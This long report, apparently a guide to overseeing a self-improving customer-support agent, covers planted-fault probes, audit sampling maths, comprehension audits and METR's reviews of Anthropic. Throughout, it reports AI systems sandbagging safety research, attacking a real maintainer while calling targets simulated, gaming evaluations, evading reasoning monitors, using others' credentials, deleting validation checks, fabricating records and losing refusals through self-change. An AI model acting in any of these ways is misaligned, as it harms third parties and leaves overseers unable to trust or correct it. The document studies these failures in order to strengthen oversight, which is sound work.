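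OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag Astra's covert underperformance in most of the sessions that first worried the company's researchers, according to the passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. IT之家 reports that an explicit decision to help less without telling the user appeared in only 0.25% of safety-related tasks in the company's internal logs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap. Astra's gap grew from about zero to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A matched test early in that stage would have found nothing, so a laboratory has to repeat the test as training goes on.

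A laboratory that relies on AI to build its safeguards has an obvious reason to run such tests. The shop could run a small version by asking the agent for two equally difficult changes, one that speeds up refunds and one that tightens the checks on them, and comparing how well it does each.

### Whether models recognise tests

Probes of an AI system are informative only if it behaves in the test roughly as it does in real use. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 made the dangerous mistake of treating real targets as part of a test. It tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and it described the people it was targeting as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs.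 No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with simulated tools. The model continues a long task from a summary of its earlier work, so they added facts to that summary showing that the maintainer was real. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation. When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds once the summary contained about four added facts. When allowed to act, it attacked in every run even with 16. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs when the summary also explicitly told it not to. Asking a model whether an action would be acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for a probe in which it can act.

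The analysis distinguishes two kinds of suspicion that distort results in opposite directions. A model may behave worse than in real use if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nothing seems to be at stake, and better if it thinks someone is testing its conduct. In a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 89% of runs wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 had also called real targets simulated.

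Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs in that evaluation, and its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2%. The later Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in none. These newer models also suspected an alignment test far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

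Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming" (reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

More realistic tests help for a while, but newer models are better at noticing that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a simulated workplace that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real deployment. UK AISI also ran tasks based on its own staff's use of a coding agent through the simulation, which separated suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. However, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according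 to the OpenAI safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Self-improvement could make the problem worse. If the shop keeps a version because it handles the same hostile messages well, that version may only have learned what those messages look like, as can happen with reused validation tasks. The shop should base its probes on real conversations and keep some of them out of the acceptance gate. Reviewers can also learn to recognise planted faults, so it is worth asking them afterwards which items they thought were planted.

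### Testing a laboratory's oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that AI companies test the oversight of their own research in a similar way, which they call oversight red-teaming. The company builds a sealed-off copy of its research environment and instructs or trains an AI system to subvert the work there, for example by sabotaging experiments or manipulating test results. The company then measures the percentage of subversive actions that its production oversight systems detect, overall and for each type of task.

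Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this test as low to moderate, mostly because the copy has to match the company's real systems and record both the attempts and the detections. The test also can't measure how often an AI system would attempt sabotage without being told to. In a similar test, OpenAI instructed models to evade the monitors that read their reasoning, and concluded that models of Astra's class could do so under adversarial conditions.

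A good score shows only that the oversight can work. A company whose monitors catch 90% of sabotage in a test may still leave some projects unmonitored or ignore the alerts. Chan and colleagues therefore also propose tracking the share of AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how much oversight it received. They expect this to take more effort than any of their other measures of oversight. They also note that overall detection rates are less sensitive to disclose than breakdowns that reveal particular lines of attack. A company could therefore publish catch rates for broad classes of fault.

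### When probes are enough

A failed probe usually justifies action by itself. If reviewers miss seven of ten incomplete logs, the team doesn't need more evidence before adding a check for them. Probes alone can also be used to compare two reviewers or detect a drop in the catch rate, as long as the faults are equally difficult and there are enough of them.

Passing the probes is enough reason to reduce human review only for low-harm, reversible changes that could also qualify for a confidence threshold and that resemble the faults the shop has planted. The probes must also be recent, since a result for March's agent may not hold for June's.

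Planted faults cannot measure the catch rate for a class of fault that nobody thought to plant. Suppose 14 of the support agent's 20 harmful changes belong to the four tested classes and the other 6 belong to untested ones. If a reviewer read all 20 and caught 70% of the 14, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 49%, if the reviewer missed all 6, to 79%, if the reviewer caught them all. Planting more faults from the same four classes would not narrow this range.

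Anthropic reports that its auditing of Mythos 5 before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incident revealed. It says that after the incident it added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. These tests should catch a repeat.

Searching for new fault classes can uncover some of them sooner. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave, and lets them adjust each attempt based on the last. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones. When a finding exposes a gap in OpenAI's tests, its researchers confirm the finding and write a new fixed test. The shop could add to its fault classes in the same way after every incident, but it has to examine changes it has already accepted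 to learn what share of its harmful changes still falls outside those classes.

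## Designing periodic human audits

To find the kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, people have to check real changes that the agent has already installed. In the shop's illustrative month, with the confidence threshold at 0.90, the agent installed 650 changes that nobody read, 5 of them harmful, and about 340 that reviewers approved, 4 or 5 of them harmful.

### What auditors examine

Unlike the original reviewer, auditors who reread an accepted change can see what happened next. For example, an instruction about refunds may have looked reasonable in March, but refund totals may have doubled by April.

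Auditors should also examine the agent as a whole, because many small changes can add up to a large one. They can read its complete current instructions and compare its performance with that of the last version a person approved. In one test of the Self-Healing Harness, the agent lost its lead over the plain version as rules accumulated, although every rule had passed the gate. Auditors who read a sample of individual rules would probably have missed this.

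The process that accepted the changes needs a separate check. Auditors can trace ten installed changes from proposal to installation, confirming that the gate ran every test, that nobody had altered the threshold, and that the reviewer named in the log spent a plausible amount of time on the change. They can also compare the agent's files with the log, since any change missing from the log bypassed the gate. A fault in the process usually affects many changes, so a small sample is often enough to find it.

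### How many audits it takes to find a fault

Suppose a share p of the accepted changes is harmful, and auditors pick n changes at random and recognise every harmful one they see. The probability that one picked change is harmless is 1 − p, so the probability that all n are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditors find at least one fault with probability d when (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − d. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

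n = ln(1 − d) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 5% fault rate and a 90% detection probability, this is −2.303 ÷ −0.0513, or 44.9, so the auditors need 45 audits. In the following table, the numbers for fault rates of 5% and above come from Bodkin and colleagues, and the 1% row comes from the same formula.

| Fault rate | Audits for 50% detection | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
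| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Auditors miss some harmful changes. If they catch a fraction c of them, each audit reveals a fault with probability c × p. Replacing p with c × p in the formula raises the number of audits needed from 45 to 65 at a 70% catch rate, and to 117 at 39%, the share of silent defects that programmers resolved in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

The formula also assumes that the pool of changes is much larger than the sample, but the shop has only 650 unread changes, so each audit noticeably shrinks the pool. If auditors pick n of the 650, each harmful change escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/650, and all 5 escape with a probability of about (1 − n/650)⁵, which falls to 10% at n = 240. At a 70% catch rate, auditors find each harmful change with probability 0.7 × n/650, and they need about 343 audits for a 90% chance of finding at least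 one. At 20 minutes each, those audits take 114 hours, almost as long as all the shop's ordinary reviews in a month.

Widespread failure takes much less auditing to detect. Suppose the agent learns to write changes that score well regardless of quality, and 20% of the unread changes are now harmful. Auditors with the same 70% catch rate need 16 audits, or just over five hours, for a 90% chance of finding one. The shop should therefore use random audits mainly to check whether its gate has stopped working, and rely on other methods to find rare faults.

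### What a clean audit proves

If auditors find no faults in n changes, the true fault rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which so clean a result would happen only 5% of the time, which means that (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With an imperfect catch rate, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (c × n).

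Suppose the shop audits 60 of its unread changes a month, which takes 20 hours. If the audit finds no harmful changes, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the harmful share at 5%, or 7.1% if auditors catch only 70% of the harmful changes they review. At 7.1%, as many as 46 of the 650 changes could be harmful. In this example 5 actually are, and the audit would miss all of them about 72% of the time, either because they weren't sampled or because the auditors didn't catch them.

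Combining seven clean months would give 420 audits and lower the limit to about 1%. But this works only if the agent and the gate stayed much the same over that time, and a self-improving agent is meant to change. The more the agent has changed since an audit, the weaker that audit is as evidence.

An audit that finds harmful changes is often more informative than one that finds none. If 5 of the 650 changes are harmful, auditors will find two or more in a sample of 60 only about 4% of the time. Two findings in one month are therefore a good reason to raise the threshold until staff know the cause. Even after one finding, it is worth searching for related changes, such as others the agent wrote in response to the same complaints.

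### Stratified and risk-based samples

A simple random sample contains few examples of anything uncommon. If the 650 unread changes consist of 500 changes to wording, 120 new skills and 30 changes to tool code, a random sample of 60 will include fewer than three changes to tool code on average. In a stratified sample, auditors draw separately from each group, for example 20 from each.

The auditors then have to weight the results. Suppose they find no faults in the wording or the skills and two in the tool code. The 10% fault rate for tool code applies to a group of only 30 changes, which suggests 3 harmful changes, or about 4 after allowing for the 70% catch rate. Without weighting, two faults in 60 audits would suggest about 22 harmful changes among the 650, which is far too high because tool code makes up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

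In a risk-based sample, auditors pick the changes that seem most likely to be harmful. They could use the flags from an AI auditor such as GPT-5.6 Luna, which had a catch rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 6% in the tampering test by Wang and colleagues. At those rates, Luna would flag about 42 of the 650 changes. Auditors with a 70% catch rate who read only those 42 would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 5 harmful changes, and would need 14 hours rather than 114. The real advantage is probably smaller, because these changes have already scored well on one automated check and the harmful ones may be hard for any model to spot.

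| Sample | What auditors can conclude | What they can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The overall fault rate, within limits, and whether it has changed | Much about rare faults or small groups |
| Stratified | The fault rate in each group and, after weighting, overall | Anything precise about a group with few audits |
| Risk-based | That particular changes are harmful | The overall fault rate, or that unflagged changes are safe |

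An operator needs some random or stratified audits to track trends and can use the remaining audit hours for risk-based ones. Bodkin and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds separately. If the operator combined the results, a better flagging tool would make the agent seem to be getting worse.

### How often to audit

Many organisations audit at fixed intervals, but a self-improving system may make 100 changes in one month and 3,000 in the next. The shop could audit after every 150 unread changes or at the end of each month, whichever comes first. The monthly limit is needed because a system can become unsafe without changing, for example when fraudsters invent a new trick or the only person who understands the refund tool leaves.

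The number of conversations each change affects matters as well as the number of changes. A new greeting may apply to thousands of conversations within a week, while a skill for damaged parcels may be used only twice. The shop can count how many conversations each unread change has affected and send the change to an auditor once the count passes a limit, say 5,000. The auditor may still miss a fault, but a person will at least have read each change that affects that many conversations.

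Frequent small audits are usually better than rare large ones. If the gate stops working the day after a monthly audit, the failure may go unnoticed for 30 days. If the shop split the 60 audits into four weekly batches of 15, it could discover the failure within about a week for the same number of hours. In the example where 20% of unread changes are harmful, a batch of 15 has a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. More frequent audits help much less with catching a single harmful change. With 60 audits a month, auditors have only a 6.5% chance of catching any particular harmful change in the month it was accepted.

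### Tracing missed defects

Staff will also find harmful changes by accident, through complaints or incidents. They can then investigate which checks each change passed and why those checks failed. Chan and colleagues propose a systematic version of this, called oversight effectiveness retrospectives, which compares defect rates across levels of oversight. To make this comparison, the company has to record how much oversight each piece of AI-generated work received when accepting it, since staff can rarely work out months later who read what.

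The comparison between reviewed and unread changes is easy to misread because riskier work usually gets more oversight. In the shop's example, 0.8% of the unread changes are harmful, compared with about 1.3% of the ordinary changes that reviewers approved. This doesn't mean that review makes changes worse, because the reviewers received the low-scoring changes, 4.3% of which were harmful, and removed most of the harmful ones. The shop should compare changes with similar scores, or occasionally send reviewers a few randomly chosen high-scoring changes.

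Retrospectives also come late and cover only the defects that somebody has found. Bodkin and colleagues note that retrospectives don't clearly show when automation has gone too far. For each missed defect, the shop should at least record how long it lasted, how many customers it affected, and how staff discovered it. If customers find most of the defects before the auditors do, the shop is auditing too little or looking in the wrong places.

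### Comprehension audits

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, whereas all of the audits above examine the system's work itself. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for AI laboratories and supported the idea with a decline in review comments that they found in open-source AI projects. They also quoted Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

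The unit of the audit is a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to the way the laboratory trains a model. It may include hundreds of code changes and agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. The audit proceeds as follows:

1. Auditors select a contribution because it is important or new, because there are signs that people reviewed it too little, or at random. They study it and prepare their questions without telling the team.
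2. They notify the team and hold a meeting soon afterwards, before the team has time to fill gaps in its knowledge. If the meeting doesn't take place within the time allowed, the contribution goes on hold.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers, and they must say if they learned something only after the work was finished.
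4. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
5. After a failure, the laboratory pauses the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including release for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures cost the unit its authority to release anything and require it to roll back affected releases.
6. The team or its managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to study. The pause stays in force during the appeal.

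The team needs to deeply understand the contribution's design, the behaviour of its software and the process behind it, and to know its results well. At least one member must be able to answer each question, but different members can answer different questions. The team fails the audit if it has a single critical gap. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that if the expert on an important system leaves, the remaining team should have about two months to regain the knowledge.

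A small version of this audit might take the shop half an hour a month. An auditor would pick one recent change to the refund tool and ask the person who approved it to explain, without using AI, how the old and new versions handle a missing order number. If that person can't explain it, the shop would stop accepting changes to the tool until somebody can.

### Objections to comprehension audits

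Bodkin and colleagues do not require teams to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field in general understands. Otherwise every team would fail, because nobody fully understands modern AI models. Researchers can still know which data they used, what their code does and which results looked odd, as they did before AI wrote the code.

Teams might also study hard just before the meeting. Short notice makes this difficult, and auditors can ask follow-up questions and check the answers against records made at the time of the decisions. Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days' notice is short enough, and a good AI tutor may teach a team a great deal in two days. But a team that studies its system out of fear of an audit still ends up understanding it, which is the audit's main purpose. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions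 checked automated advice more carefully.

Audits could also make engineers scapegoats for systems they can't control. The proposal forbids discipline or poor performance reviews because of an audit, and makes an executive responsible for fixing a failure. But colleagues will know whose team held up a release, so some informal blame seems unavoidable.

The most fundamental disagreement is whether humans need to understand the work if AI can review it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that the requirement for human understanding should stand until a developer makes a strong case that its system is safe without it. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. But nobody has shown how much human understanding helps either, and even attentive reviewers miss many faults. A team can understand its work perfectly and still be wrong about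 whether it is safe. Also, because different people may answer different questions, everyone could miss a fault in how two parts interact.

Competitive pressure may be the hardest problem in practice. A laboratory that pauses a release loses time to its rivals, so it has a reason to make the audits easier to pass. Bodkin and colleagues hope that transparency and the laboratories' own interest in safety will counteract this pressure, but they consider external mandates the strongest remedy.

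No laboratory has piloted the method, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. They propose a three-month trial in which two outside auditors conduct at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. The trial would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, and failures would not stop any work. The auditors would grade separately at first, to test whether they agree at least 90% of the time. If they found no gaps, the trial could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were too easy. Including a few people who had only skimmed the work they were explaining might help distinguish the two, just as planted faults test a reviewer.

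### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside auditors have already examined how well a laboratory's evidence supports its claims about automating its own research. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development.

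METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. Without other evidence about the model, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep some of its evidence private.

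Later in the year, METR investigated the acceleration itself. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and surveys. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

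METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's score rose before and after October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the finding that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

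The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, the later acceleration would look larger than it was. Considering all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

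METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, mostly by helping human researchers rather than working alone. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But METR's February objection had been a good one, since AI had apparently sped up research a great deal without fully automating it.

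### What the redactions concealed

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence under terms that let it remove any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers can see where evidence is missing but can't judge it. This limitation matters most for the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might stop research from accelerating further. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks for the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, and METR says its view changed several times as more information came in.

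Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster. The second reason has some force, since faster progress elsewhere would add to the risks METR was studying. As a compromise, a second independent group could read the full version and report whether it agrees with METR.

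Access still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports that outsiders could not have found. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

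By the time that review appeared on 5 November, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and another in September or October, according to the dates in The Indian Express. An audit schedule tied to published reports can therefore fall two models behind. If audits were tied to model changes instead, a new one would be due whenever a stronger model started to help with research, whether or not the company planned to release it.

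### Auditor independence

Auditors are independent if the people they examine can't choose the evidence, change the findings or punish them for an unwelcome result. METR is independent in some of these ways. It is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict checked that person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. This may put more pressure on evaluators than money does, because they can't do their work without access.

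The terms have varied from one METR project to the next:

- In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could not veto the publication, but they could redact their own information or leave silently at any point before approving its use.
- Anthropic could veto or redact the October review of its misalignment risks by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.
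- In the November assessment, Anthropic could redact, but METR could disclose that it had done so.

A veto does damage even if the company never uses it, because readers of a published review can't know whether the company suppressed others. A right to leave silently has a similar effect, since outsiders can't tell a company that withdrew from one that never took part. METR's right to disclose redactions is an improvement on both. It would be better still if the company could not choose its auditor, though this would probably require a law. Bodkin and colleagues regard this restriction as a strong protection against conflicts of interest.

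A 2026 framework by Brundage and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise, grades audits of AI companies by how much confidence they justify. Its AI assurance levels run from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upwards, outside auditors need deep access for months at a time, including the right to interview staff about how processes work in practice. They examine the company's governance, risk management, security and safety processes as well as its systems. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic came close to AAL-2 in length and access but covered a much narrower question. Bodkin and colleagues think AAL-2 would give auditors enough time and access for comprehension audits, which the framework does not include.

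The shop's auditor should not be the person who approved the changes or someone whose bonus depends on the agent's customer ratings, but the shop doesn't need an outside firm for every weekly audit. The auditor should draw the sample directly from the installation log, since the agent or its team could leave changes out of a list they prepared. The auditor should send findings to the shop's owner and the team at the same time. The shop should change auditors from time to time, because someone who has read the same agent's work for a year may come to share its assumptions.

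## How much human review each deployment stage needs

The shop can use evidence from thresholds, probes and audits to decide how many of its support agent's changes people should read. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a system needs and the oversight it gets. A new system needs a lot of oversight because nobody has a record of how its changes turn out. An operator can keep the gap small by reviewing heavily at first and then less as the record grows.

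The four stages below combine the methods described so far. They are a synthesis, not an established standard, and their figures are illustrative.

### Four stages of review

| Stage | What people review each month | Probes | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only: the agent writes changes, but none take effect | About 300 of the 1,000 proposals, picked at random | Hostile messages to a copy of the agent, and 40 planted faults to measure the reviewers' catch rate | A check that the logs are complete and rollback works |
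| Full approval: a person approves every change | All 1,000 | Ten planted faults with harmless twins, and fixed safety tests after each batch | About 20 approved changes, reread by someone else |
| Threshold review: people approve high-consequence and low-confidence changes | 350 (50 high-consequence and 300 low-confidence) | The same number, submitted at the start of the acceptance gate, and the same safety tests | 60 of the 650 unread changes, in weekly batches, and the agent's complete instructions |
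| Sampled review: people approve high-consequence changes and read a random sample of the rest | 150 (50 high-consequence and 100 others) | Five planted faults with twins in the reviewers' sample, and the same safety tests | The 100 sampled changes and the agent's complete instructions |

Before the agent starts work, the shop should write down what evidence it will require to enter each stage and what would be a reason to leave it. Otherwise, staff will be tempted to explain away a bad result once they are used to the lighter workload.

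| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Reasons to move back |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | Protected tests, logs and gate, and a rollback that staff have tried | Pause the agent if it alters a protected part or staff can't restore an earlier version |
| Full approval | Useful proposals, a measured catch rate for each fault class, and enough reviewer hours | A change that bypassed the gate, or a catch rate below 50% |
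| Threshold review | A threshold that meets its risk limit on newly labelled changes, and a score that the agent can't influence | Two harmful changes in a month's audit, an unexplained rise in the share passing unread, or a failed safety test |
| Sampled review | A harmful rate below 1% among ordinary changes, with 95% confidence | One serious harmful change or two of any kind in a month's sample, or a failed safety test |

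A new underlying model is a reason to return to full approval from either of the later stages.

Different kinds of change can be at different stages. For example, the shop might review only a sample of wording changes while a person still approves every change to tool code. High-consequence changes need a person's approval at every stage where they can take effect.

The proposal-only stage is the only one in which the agent stays the same while people collect evidence about it. Many operators will still want to skip it, because they get no benefit from the agent's ideas during this stage. And because the proposals never take effect, people can't see how customers would react to them or how later changes would build on them.

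### Comparing the stages on the shop's figures

The table compares the three stages in which changes take effect, using 20 minutes per review and a 70% catch rate. It leaves out the time spent on probes and separate audits.

| Stage | Review hours a month | Harmful changes caught | Harmful changes that remain, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 333 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Threshold review at 0.90 | 117 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
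| Sampled review | 50 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

In sampled review, people catch on average 1.4 of the 2 harmful high-consequence changes. The sample contains 100 of the 950 ordinary changes, so on average it includes 1.9 of the 18 harmful ones, and reviewers recognise 1.3 of those. If they read the sample after installation, these 1.3 will already have affected some customers.

Threshold review takes 67 more hours than sampled review and catches about 8 more harmful changes, or one for every 9 extra hours. Full approval takes another 217 hours and catches only 3.5 more, or one for every 62 extra hours. For this agent, threshold review is therefore the best choice of the three, unless preventing a typical harmful change is worth more than 62 hours of a reviewer's time to the shop.

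Sampled review catches fewer harmful changes here than threshold review would in the same 50 hours. A threshold of 0.80 would leave 13.7 harmful changes undetected instead of 17.3, because reviewers would read the 100 lowest-scoring changes rather than a random 100. But a random sample measures the harmful rate without relying on the score, which matters more once harmful changes are rare. If only 2 of the 950 ordinary changes were harmful and they scored in the same pattern, the extra 67 hours for threshold review would catch less than one more harmful change a month.

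### An entry test for sampled review

To enter sampled review, the shop has to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of ordinary changes are harmful. By the rule of three, this means reviewing about 300 randomly chosen changes and finding none harmful (3 ÷ 0.01). If reviewers catch only 70% of harmful changes, they have to review about 430 (3 ÷ 0.007), which takes 143 hours. This adds no work during full approval, because people already review every change.

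The support agent would almost certainly fail. About 1.9% of its ordinary changes are harmful, so reviewers who catch 70% of harmful changes would find five or six among 430. The chance of finding none is about 0.3%.

The test rejects many agents that meet the standard. An agent whose true rate of harmful changes was 0.77%, the rate among the 650 changes above the 0.90 threshold, would have only about a 10% chance of passing. To have an 80% chance, an agent needs a true rate of about 0.07%. The shop can make the test less strict by allowing one harmful change and reading about 680 changes instead of 430, but it must choose this version before it sees any results.

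An agent that can retake the test is more likely to pass by luck. An agent with a harmful rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing once, but if it takes a new test every month for a year, its chance of passing at least once is 46%. The shop should require a reason for each new attempt, such as a repaired fault, and use a stricter limit for later attempts.

### How much evidence survives a self-change

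At 950 ordinary changes a month, 430 changes take about two weeks. During full approval, the agent would install more than 400 changes in those two weeks, so the agent at the end of the test would differ from the one at the start.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent's safety can change as it improves itself through changes to its model weights, memory, tools and workflow. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour "misevolution". No outside attacker was trying to corrupt the agents' learning.

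In one experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and saved a summary of the strategies it had learned, while the model's weights stayed the same. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Even an accurate safety test of the original agent would have been almost useless for predicting its behavior three rounds later.

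Workflow changes had a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let AFlow, the workflow-searching system from the tampering study, improve a coding agent over 20 iterations. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although it was clearly unsafe to begin with. A reviewer who read the new workflow without running it would probably have approved it, because generating three answers and choosing the best looks harmless. But the selection step tended to prefer more detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous.

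In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent much like the support agent stored its past conversations and their ratings, and the researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its safety was stable on the first five tests, with no sign of the coming collapse, but had collapsed by the sixth, at round 60. Between those last two tests, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The experiment used only ten questions and one simulated history, so it can't show how often such collapses happen, but it shows that one can happen within ten conversations.

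Safety fell gradually when models trained themselves on data they had generated. Regular tests can detect a gradual decline from the trend in their results, but detecting a sudden collapse requires a test soon after the event that causes it. The shop should therefore rerun its refund tests after each batch of changes and whenever the agent stores a new lesson about refunds.

Evidence for a change can also stop applying when the agent uses the change for a new purpose. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could create a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it on a riskier one, such as unpacking an archive from an untrusted source. Averaged over eight models, the second task went wrong in 65.5% of cases. Some tools were faulty from the start, but others were sound and the agent skipped checks the new job required. A skill the shop approved for damaged parcels needs a new review before the agent uses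 it to handle refunds.

The models in these experiments are old, and the agents had no acceptance gate, so the sizes of the drops don't carry over to a current system. The researchers also wrote some of the stored memories by hand to create temptation. The experiments still show that useful-looking changes, made for ordinary reasons, can remove a safeguard that earlier tests had confirmed.

Simple repairs only partly restored the agents' refusal rates. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the AFlow workflow raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. After a failed safety test, the shop would do better to restore the last version that passed than to add a warning to the faulty one.

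If the tests, logs and gate are protected parts, what the shop knows about them remains valid after the agent changes. The reviewers' catch rate also holds for a while, unless the agent starts to write different kinds of changes or explain them differently. Evidence about the agent's behaviour expires fastest. The shop can still use it after a batch of changes only if the fixed safety tests give the same results as before, and even then only for the behaviour those tests cover.

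### Moving back quickly

Sampled review is slow to reveal that an agent has become less safe. Suppose the agent qualified with a very low rate of harmful changes and then returned to 1.9%. With 100 sampled changes a month and a 70% catch rate, reviewers would find two or more harmful changes in only about 38% of months. The chance of at least one such month in three is about 76%. The safety tests therefore have to provide most of the early warning.

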